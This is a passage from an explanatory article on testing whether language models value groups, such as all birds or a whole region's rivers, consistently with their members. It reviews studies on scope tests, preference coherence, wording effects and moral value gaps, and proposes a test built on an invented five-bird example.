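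One policy raised every area by one level. Another raised every area worse than Level 3 to Level 3, and the most ambitious raised every area worse than Level 2 to Level 2. The Level 2 policy therefore included all the improvements in the Level 3 policy and more.

The smallest area was the household's local watershed, the land that drains into its local waterways. A watershed elsewhere was the same size, and a full region that included the household's home was about 25 times as large.

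Each model voted ten times on each of the nine policies at every combination of ten annual taxes, from $20 to $3,000, and three household incomes. That makes 2,700 votes per model and 16,200 across all six models. Only two votes were unreadable. Alexander and Kling defined a policy's price as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes. They also fitted a smooth curve to the votes to get a more precise price and a margin of error.

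The models did well on the nested improvements. They put the Level 3 policy above the Level 2 policy that contained it in only one comparison, by Claude Haiku 4.5 at the lowest income, and the difference was small enough to be noise.

The models differed more clearly on the nested areas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the full region a lower price than the local watershed in five of eight comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two newest models, passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

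A prototype account could explain this difference between improvements and areas. Cleaner water makes a typical stretch of river better, so a model that priced only a typical stretch would still rank the Level 2 policy higher. Adding more rivers doesn't improve a typical stretch, so the nested areas are a better test of whether a model neglects size.

### How much the failures show

Alexander and Kling report only one of the five region failures as statistically significant. It came from Sonnet 4.5 on the Level 3 policy at an income of $35,000, where the fitted price was $919 for the region and $1,620 for the local watershed. None of GPT-4o's failures was significant. If a model valued the two areas equally, random variation alone would often make the region's fitted price slightly lower. Most of these failures are therefore better evidence that the models added little for the extra land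 than that they valued the region less.

The models' tendency to approve local improvements may also have contributed. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o voted yes for improvements to the local watershed at almost any price, but their votes on the watershed elsewhere varied with price. If the word "local" makes a model more likely to vote yes, the local policy will look more valuable than it should.

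The top tax of $3,000 makes the passes harder to interpret. When a model still voted yes at least half the time at $3,000, its price could have been $3,100 or $30,000. Economists call such a price censored. If both policies' prices were censored, Alexander and Kling couldn't tell which was higher, so they left the comparison unscored. This happened often at the highest income.

The models that respond worst to price therefore had the fewest chances to fail. Haiku 4.5 voted yes on every watershed policy at $75,000, so its answers to those questions could not reveal a violation. A comparison could also count as a pass when only the larger good was censored, or when both goods got the same price. With ten tax levels, equal prices can hide small differences. For example, Sonnet 5 passed every scored comparison, even though some of its fitted prices at $75,000 were lower, but not significantly,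 for the region than for the local watershed.

The fitted prices also allow a rough check on how the models valued the region. These are for the Level 3 policy at an income of $75,000, next to the average for people in the original survey:

| | Local watershed | Watershed elsewhere | Full region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,220 | $485 | $1,058 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,184 | $541 | $1,747 |
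| GPT-4o | $2,945 | $617 | $2,657 |
| People | $217 | $95 | $207 |

If Sonnet 5 priced the region by its average part, and the rest of the region was worth about as much as the watershed elsewhere, the price would be

(1 × 1,220 + 24 × 485) / 25 ≈ $514

Its actual price was about twice that, and close to the price of the local watershed alone. People's price for the region was also about twice the average calculated this way, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times the average. Both were again close to the local price. This looks more like pricing a group by its most valued part, as people seem to do with mixed lists, than like averaging. The prototype account could also explain these prices if the home watershed is the part that comes to mind first. The prices can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the home watershed is both the most valued part and the most familiar one.

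GPT-5.6 Terra is the only model in the table that priced the region well above the local watershed. But the extra $563 for about 24 more watersheds' worth of land is barely more than its $541 price for one watershed elsewhere. These prices may still be consistent, because each additional river may matter less than the one before and a household's budget is limited. They do show that a scope test is easy to pass when one good is 25 times as large as the other.

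There are other reasons for caution. The two newest models had no fixed version number, and the votes on the watersheds and the region at $75,000 took place a week apart, so they may have come from different versions. But the votes at $35,000 took place within two days, and both models passed those too. Alexander and Kling also note that a model could pass by using a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, or because it had read about scope tests in training. The passing prices were also much higher than people's. At $75,000, Sonnet 5's averaged about four times the human figures, and Terra's about six times.

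### Why an adviser's inconsistency matters more

People in the original survey also priced the region slightly below the local watershed for all three improvements, though always within noise. Alexander and Kling still fault Sonnet 4.5 for doing the same because, when the model acts as an adviser, its inconsistency could cost someone else money.

In Sonnet 4.5's significant failure, its fitted prices were $1,620 for the local policy and $919 for the regional one. If either policy cost the household $1,200 a year in tax, these prices imply that the model would usually recommend the local policy and advise against the regional one. That would be bad advice for any household that doesn't object to clean rivers elsewhere, because the regional policy would clean the same local rivers and many others for the same tax.

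Such advice could be sensible if the same tax might not pay for a region 25 times as large. But the survey specified what each policy would deliver, so a model that gave the advice for that reason would be answering a different question. The stricter standard also fits some roles better than others. If a researcher asks a model to predict how a household will vote, reproducing people's inconsistencies may be what makes the prediction accurate.

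None of this tested a category such as birds against its typical member. The regions were areas on a map, and one of them was the household's home. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is closer in subject. It reports values fitted to outcomes such as saving different numbers of animals or people. For Qwen3.5 9B, saving two humans had a value of 2.27 and saving 60 had a value of 2.91. The value rises with the number, as a scope test requires, but the outcomes stated the number explicitly, and people also pay attention to size when the number is explicit.

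### Whether prices match direct comparisons

If a model says that saving birds is worth $50 and saving robins is worth $60, it has priced a whole below one of its parts. This may be because its prices are unreliable even for goods that don't contain each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Their experiment shows how large an inconsistency can be when neither good contains the other.

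They gave six models a short description of a person, such as someone whose main priority is a low fare, and asked two kinds of question. One was the most that the person would pay for an item. The other presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If the value of an offer is the item's worth minus its price, the answers should agree:

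price change = (worth of second − its price) − (worth of first − its price)

Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and $180 for another, and the listed prices are $250 and $150. The first room costs $50 less than the person would pay and the second costs $30 less, so the second would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model instead answers that the second room could cost $15 more and be equally attractive, the two answers differ by $35 and favour different rooms.

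Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, fifteen times each. They then looked for the set of values, one per item, that best reproduced the model's average answers. Apart from some random variation, the remaining error was inconsistency that no set of values could remove. The table shows that error as a percentage of the listed prices. The last column shows the number of pairs for which the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

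| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Clear reversals, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

Each model took nine tests, one for each combination of item type and description of the person. Five models were significantly inconsistent in all nine, and Qwen was significantly inconsistent in four. Qwen's errors were no smaller than the other models', but its answers seem to have varied more between runs, which makes a lasting inconsistency harder to detect.

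The figures for hotels are high partly because of the design. There were only three kinds of room, so three values had to account for 23 answers. For flights, 19 values had to account for 38 answers, which makes a good fit much easier. The hotel questions also included some strange offers, such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night.

The direct comparisons didn't always agree with one another either. A model might compare a small apartment with a large one directly, or compare small with medium and then medium with large, and the two steps should add up to the direct answer. Between 6% and 69% of these checks failed, depending on the model, though the errors were usually smaller than those between prices and comparisons. In another test, on four series of items, the average error rose from between 0.5% and 8.3% of the price with two steps to between 10.5% and 36.2% with sixteen. A tester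 who compares robins with songbirds, songbirds with birds and birds with animals could accumulate errors in the same way.

These results assume that money has the same value to a person however much they have already spent, which is less realistic for expensive apartments than for cheap flights. Ford and colleagues also didn't collect answers from people, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent. A 20% gap between two prices for birds could easily come from the questions themselves, so a gap between a group and its members would count as evidence about inclusion only if it were larger than the gaps the same model produces for unrelated goods.

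### Longer descriptions and higher prices

The amount of detail in a description can also change a price. Reusens and colleagues noticed that their models valued access to a hotel's club at two to four times what people would pay for it. The club's description was unusually long and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut it to a statement that the guest had access to the club, the value placed on access fell by almost half on average in all three models.

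They then lengthened the description of the harbour view by mentioning famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets. The price of the view nearly doubled for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

Length alone may not have caused this. The extra words about the view also praised it, and the extra words about the club told the model what the guest would get. A club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might not, so paying more for the longer description could be reasonable. A test to separate these explanations would need to add neutral words of the same length, or state the club's services elsewhere in the prompt for both versions.

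The experiment resembles the unpacking effect in support theory, where listing the parts of a category makes it seem more probable, although it doesn't compare a category with its members. Listing what the club includes made it seem more valuable, so a list of different birds might get a higher price than the word "birds". A model might put a higher price on a robin than on all birds if the question describes the robin's song and red breast but only says "birds" for the group. A fair comparison would describe both in equally neutral terms and at about the same length.

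## Choices between groups and choices between their members

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which language models choose between two categories, such as biological groups, and then between the members of each. Some of the closest experiments show that models favour members of certain groups, but don't test whether models favour the groups themselves. Others compare a model's general principles with its choices in particular cases, or its choices from large sets of options with its choices from small ones.

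### Themes among fictional cities

Blumer and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 names of fictional cities and kept 199 after removing a duplicate. The names came in runs with a common theme, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. A language model that wasn't told where the names came from sorted them into 19 themes, including mythology, medieval trades and worlds from the video game The Sims 4.

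When Gemini chose between pairs of names, its choices followed these themes. It favored names of ancient cities, mythological places and Sims worlds under nearly all of the fifty wordings, and it tended to reject names based on medieval trades and chess. Random groupings of the same names didn't produce differences this large.

This is a pattern at the level of groups, because a name's theme helps predict whether the model will choose it. But the researchers only tested choices between individual names. They never asked the model whether it preferred mythological names to names from medieval trades, and the questions didn't mention the themes. If asked, the model might have given an answer that matched its choices, or it might have said it preferred the medieval names.

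The model may not have been responding to the themes. The models in this study tended to reject longer city names and to prefer names that start with a vowel. The medieval trades include long names such as Lumberjack's Mill and Blacksmith's Forge, while six of the eight mythological names start with a vowel, such as Avalon and Atlantis. These two tendencies alone could therefore look like a preference about themes. Blumer and colleagues checked that the themes didn't depend on the order of the list, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The smaller themes also rest on little evidence. Each name appeared in two pairs, so the six chess names took part in twelve pairs at most, even though the model was given each pair a hundred times.

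It is risky to infer a model's preferences between groups from its preferences within them, or the reverse. For example, the Gemini models tended to prefer names from themes that came later in the list, but within a theme, Gemini 3 Flash chose the earlier name 56% of the time.

### Values fitted to 500 outcomes

The forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues collected from 23 models cover a much wider range of options, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid hitting the Earth. When the researchers fitted a number to each outcome, they treated its value as varying randomly around an average, so that

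P(A chosen over B) = Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the averages are equal. If A's average is 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

The fitted numbers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The fit is similarly good for newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the fitted numbers predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from fitting, across seven models and four subjects. For outcomes about animals, the figure was 93.7%.

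Mazeika and colleagues also came closest to testing the averaging condition. "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" can come true through any of several candidates, so its value should be the average of the values of each candidate winning, weighted by that candidate's chance of being the winner if a Democrat wins. They found that the outcome's value and this average were roughly equal. Across outcomes of this kind, the gap was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.68).

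This suggests that more capable models come close to averaging, at least for outcomes like elections. But a small average gap doesn't show that every group's value falls between the values of its parts. If two candidates are worth 1.0 and 1.2, a group value of 1.3 is within 0.3 of any average of the two but still breaks the condition. The election example also doesn't distinguish well between averaging and valuing a group by its prototype. A model probably assigns similar values to candidates from one party, so using only the likeliest nominee's value could give nearly the same answer as averaging over all of them. A better test would use a group whose typical member is worth much more or much less than the group's average.

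It is also unclear whether the fitted numbers can be averaged, because the distances between them come from how reliably a model makes a choice, which isn't the same as how much the choice matters. A model that always takes $11 over $10 would show a large gap between them, even though the difference is only a dollar. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the value of an explicit lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, came closer to the average of its prizes in larger models, so the distances seem at least roughly usable for those models.

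### What a good fit can miss

A good overall fit is little evidence that a model values nested options consistently, because the fitting method doesn't require their values to be related. Suppose a model always chooses as if a songbird is worth 6, a seabird is worth 4, and a random draw between the two is worth 7. These values fit its choices perfectly, and the choices contain no cycles, but the values break the averaging condition. The same is true of any consistent error about nested options: it doesn't reduce the fit.

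Less consistent errors could also go unnoticed. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. If fifty of those were nested and the fitted values got them all wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. Many of the other pairs are easy choices, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid impact.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) concluded that models' preferences are less coherent than earlier work had suggested, even without nested options. It used 100 "ladders", each a series of statements that vary step by step, and compared every step with 30 fixed statements, twenty times per pair. Reasoning before answering seemed to matter more for coherence than a model's size. The ladder design is closer to a test of nested categories because it tests whether related options get suitably related answers.

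*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does. The questions covered city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas, and each pair appeared in both orders and under four prompts. If a model ranks birds differently depending on the prompt, fitting a single score to each bird may mix several consistent rankings into one that the model never uses.

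### Dogs, pigs and farmed animals

Research on bias against animals comes closest to the subject of birds and mammals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave seven models dilemmas about two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs. The models nearly always saved one person, even when the other boat held a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs.

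The models never had to choose between dogs and pigs, so the results don't show that they were neutral between them. Because the models almost always chose the person over either animal, they could value a dog much more than a pig without changing the results. A choice between one dog and one pig would show whether they prefer one.

In another experiment, the researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. For pigs, cows and chickens, which people in Western countries usually farm, the models approved or raised no objection in 59.4% of their answers on average. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they refused 95% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an exception and objected to 71.1% of the prompts about farmed animals.

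These results don't necessarily conflict with those from the sinking boats, because the experiments tested different things. A model could value a dog and a pig equally and still refuse to discuss eating dogs because most of its users would find the subject disturbing. The phrases also named individual species. As with the city themes, the researchers grouped the answers into farmed and non-farmed animals, and the models never gave a view on farmed animals as a group.

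The models expressed less bias against animals than people did in their general attitudes, but they favoured humans more strongly than people did when choosing between the boats. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more bias against animals, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, compared with about 3.6 for people. The scale is based on responses to general statements, such as that humans have the right to use animals however they want. These results don't strictly conflict, since someone can oppose cruelty to animals and still think a human life should come first. But they show that a model's answers to general statements are a poor guide to how it will trade one life against another.

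The preference for humans also depended on which animal was involved and how the question described it. In another set of dilemmas, a human and a chimpanzee needed the same medicine. When the question described them as having equal mental abilities, all seven models expressed no preference. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five of the seven favoured it. The typical animal in a model's training text is probably much less capable than a human, so a general preference for humans over animals might not apply to this chimpanzee. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest that the models may be responding to mental capacity rather than species, but warn that mentioning capacity may have increased its influence on the answers.

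### General principles and particular cases

Other researchers have compared the values a model endorses with the values its choices favour. This comparison is useful because "I care about privacy", like "I prefer birds", covers many cases without listing them. However, a value such as privacy isn't a category with dilemmas as its members, because one dilemma can involve several values.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked two models' values once by their answers to questions about those values and once by their choices in risky situations. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For both models, privacy ranked fourteenth based on their answers but first based on their choices.

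Some of this disagreement may come from unreliable answers to the general questions. The researchers measured how well each model's rankings agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Claude's stated rankings scored 0.55 across five wordings, while the rankings inferred from its choices scored 0.76 across five kinds of situation. But noise weakens a correlation, and probably wouldn't turn a strong positive one negative.

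The choice of dilemmas probably matters too. If the dilemmas involve serious invasions of privacy, a model could reasonably favour privacy in them and still rank it low in general. Similarly, if a question about birds mentions an oil spill, the birds are more likely to be seabirds than songbirds. An average over particular cases can be compared with a general answer only if both cover the same cases with similar weights.

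*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) tried to control for this by specifying the situation in both questions. In one example, about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power as a value but then selected the action that expressed it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) similarly compares the principles models give in answer to general prompts with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Mahajan and colleagues found that the size of such gaps also depends on the question format.

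Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated from its choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. A claim to value all lives equally would contradict its choices because that claim allows no exceptions, whereas "I prefer birds" is compatible with many choices in favour of mammals.

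A general preference can also be read off the choices without asking for it. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave twenty models 1,730 dilemmas, such as whether a woman should press her brother to confess an affair or keep his secret. Each dilemma set two values against each other. Among models that were consistent enough to analyse, and in cases where a model gave the same answer to all four versions of the question, the choices favoured:

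- truth over loyalty, 93% of the time
- long-term over short-term interests, 84%
- the community over the individual, 72%
- mercy over justice, 68%

A model's statement that it prefers truth to loyalty would fit these choices well, since people usually allow exceptions to such statements. A stated preference for mercy over justice would call for more caution, because nearly a third of the choices went the other way. The percentages also exclude cases where a model's answers varied, so they may make the preferences look more uniform than they are.

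### Larger and smaller sets of options

When a group stands for whichever member the model picks, the model's choices should follow contraction consistency, the rule that an option chosen from a large set is also chosen from any smaller set drawn from it that still contains that option. For example, a painting that a model picks from a museum's whole collection should also beat every other painting there one at a time. Mazeika and colleagues collected data that allow a rough check of this. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a museum in Boston, and compared the answers with values fitted to the models' choices between pairs.

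In the largest models, just over 60% of the free answers were the option with the highest fitted value. The rest aren't all violations. Two paintings may be so close in value that random variation decides between them, or a model may fail to recall a painting when the options aren't listed.

Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, directly varied the number of actions that models chose from. They had GPT-4o write moral dilemmas and kept 1,079. Each dilemma has six possible actions, which reflect different moral concerns such as care, fairness, authority or sanctity. The models judged each action alone, then chose from all fifteen pairs, all twenty sets of three and the full set of six.

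GPT-4o seldom chose the action based on sanctity from a larger set, but it accepted that action fairly often when it was the only one offered. Llama 3 70B often chose the action based on authority from a larger set but rejected it when it was the only one offered. Neither result breaks contraction consistency, though the researchers describe both as inconsistent. A question about one action has two options, taking it or not, and the set of six doesn't include doing nothing. GPT-4o may have found the sanctity action acceptable but not the best, and Llama may have found the authority action the least bad of six it disliked. The pairs and triples are a better test because the full set contains all of their options, so an action chosen from the six should also be chosen from every pair that includes it.

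If a model breaks the rule, the pattern of violations may help explain why. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) considers a family in which a child chooses from small menus and a parent from large ones. Each follows their own ranking, so as a menu shrinks, the choice can break contraction consistency only once, when the child takes over from the parent. A model might similarly use one rule for wide categories such as animals and another for narrow ones such as seabirds. Its answers would then change unexpectedly at only one step in the chain from animals to birds to seabirds.

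The prompts in the One-Word Census, in which 105 models each named one member of a category, include several nested pairs. Animals contain mammals, birds, reptiles and insects, plants contain trees and flowers, and brands contain car brands. Parikh didn't use them to test contraction consistency, and most of the published favourites can't reveal a violation. For example, the most common brand was Nike, which isn't a car brand, so naming Toyota as a car brand is consistent with that choice. But a model that named the tortoise as an animal should also name it as a reptile. Parikh released all the answers, so anyone could check whether the models follow the rule in such cases.

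Diamond's share of the answers rose from 30% to 88% when the question asked for "a precious stone" instead of a gemstone. Sapphire had made up 27%, ruby 21% and emerald 14%, so their combined share fell from 62% to at most 12%. Jewellers traditionally use "precious stones" only for diamonds and these three gems. If the phrase has that meaning here, it rules out other gemstones but keeps all four of these. Regularity says that removing options never makes a remaining option less likely, so on that reading it fails for at least sapphire and ruby.

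Only 44 of the 105 models were asked about precious stones, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because sapphire had been the favourite gemstone of 41 of those 44 in an earlier round. A better explanation is that "precious stone" brings diamonds to mind more strongly than "gemstone" does. The models may also have treated the two phrases as synonyms, in which case the result is an effect of wording and the sets aren't nested. Either way, these answers show which example comes to mind, not which stone a model would rather have.

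### How to test group preferences directly

A direct test would ask the same model about a group and its members, and fix the meaning of the group so that the two sets of answers have to agree. The averaging condition is a good choice for this, because a tester can state the probabilities in the question. The test could go as follows:

1. Tell the model that a rescue centre has five birds, name them, and explain that the centre can save either one particular bird or one drawn at random with equal chances. Keep this description the same in every question.
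2. Choose birds that range from very typical to very atypical, and make sure that the typical ones aren't close to the average in value. Ask the model for typicality ratings in separate conversations, since its typical bird may differ from people's, and check that it counts all five as birds.
3. Measure each bird's value by offering the model a choice between saving that bird for certain and some chance of saving a more valued animal, such as an otter. If the model is indifferent at a 40% chance of saving the otter, the bird is worth 40 on a scale where the otter is worth 100 and saving nothing is worth 0.
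4. Measure the value of the randomly drawn bird in the same way.
5. Repeat every question in both orders and under several wordings, each in a new conversation, and use the variation to estimate the error in each value.
6. Average the values of the five birds and compare the result with the value of the random draw.

Testing the five birds and the random draw would require 5,400 answers, with nine different chances of saving the otter, two orders, five wordings and ten repetitions for each. That is about a third as many answers as in Alexander and Kling's test of policies for cleaner rivers.

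Asking in both orders is especially important here because the method is meant to find the point of indifference, where position affects choices most. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, position never decided seven models' choices when one option was better in every respect. It decided 14% of choices when the options involved a trade-off and 42% when they were equal in value. A tester who always listed the bird first could therefore get the wrong point of indifference for every bird.

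The wordings should differ in form as well as vocabulary. Yuan and colleagues asked models either to choose between two actions or to say whether the first was better than the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer in 96.1% of cases when they reversed the order of the actions, but in 82.7% across all four combinations of question form and order. Repeating one question many times can't reveal this kind of variation. For the same reason, Blumer and colleagues counted each pair of names only once in their significance tests, even though they asked about it a hundred times.

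The text around the question also needs to stay the same whether it asks about a group or its members. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked twelve models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The models chose the expensive product about three and a half times as often when the purchase was described as a treat rather than an ordinary purchase. Mentioning a charity appeal only in the question about the whole group could have a similar effect.

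Given the results of *Incoherent Values?*, the test would be worth running both with the model's reasoning switched on and with it switched off. A question of fact would also be worth adding, because if a model can work out the average weight of the five birds but gets their average value wrong, poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. The factual question tests a judgment, so it shouldn't count towards the score for preferences.

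### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose three models all give the five birds these values, and all rate the robin as the most typical:

| Bird | Value |
|---|---|
| Robin | 40 |
| Sparrow | 35 |
| Gull | 35 |
| Ostrich | 60 |
| Penguin | 80 |

A model that averages the birds' values should value the random draw at 250 / 5 = 50, while one that uses the robin's value for all the birds should value it at 40.

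Suppose also that each measured value has a standard error of 3. The average of five values is more precise, with a standard error of 3/√5 ≈ 1.3. The standard errors of the two comparisons are then

random draw minus average: √(3² + 1.3²) ≈ 3.3

random draw minus robin: √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

If the tester treats a gap of more than two standard errors as real, the random draw has to differ from the average by more than 6.6, or from the robin by more than 8.4.

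| Model | Value of the random draw | Gap from the average | Gap from the robin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | +1 | +11 | Fits averaging |
| B | 41 | −9 | +1 | Fits prototype substitution |
| C | 45 | −5 | +5 | Fits either, given the noise |

Model C needs more testing, and four times as many answers, spread over more wordings, would roughly halve the standard errors. If its value then moved to 49, averaging would be the better explanation. If it stayed at 45, neither rule would fit, and the model might be using something in between, such as an average that gives the robin extra weight.

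Model B could also have produced this result by averaging the birds correctly and then subtracting 9 points for uncertainty. The tester can check this by replacing the penguin with a crow worth 35, which lowers the average from 50 to 41 but keeps the robin. A model that relies on the robin should still value the draw at about 41, while one that averages and subtracts points for uncertainty should drop to about 32. The standard error of this change is about 4.2, so a drop of 9 would be just large enough to detect.

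Counting wins between individual animals, as in the opening case, would give the wrong result here. Suppose all three models value a hedgehog at 45. The hedgehog wins three of the five pairs, beating the robin, the sparrow and the gull but losing to the ostrich and the penguin. Given a choice between the hedgehog and a bird drawn at random from the original five, model A should choose the bird and model B the hedgehog. A tester who expected the group choice to match the majority of the pairs would mark model A as inconsistent and model B as consistent, although A, not B, follows the averaging condition.
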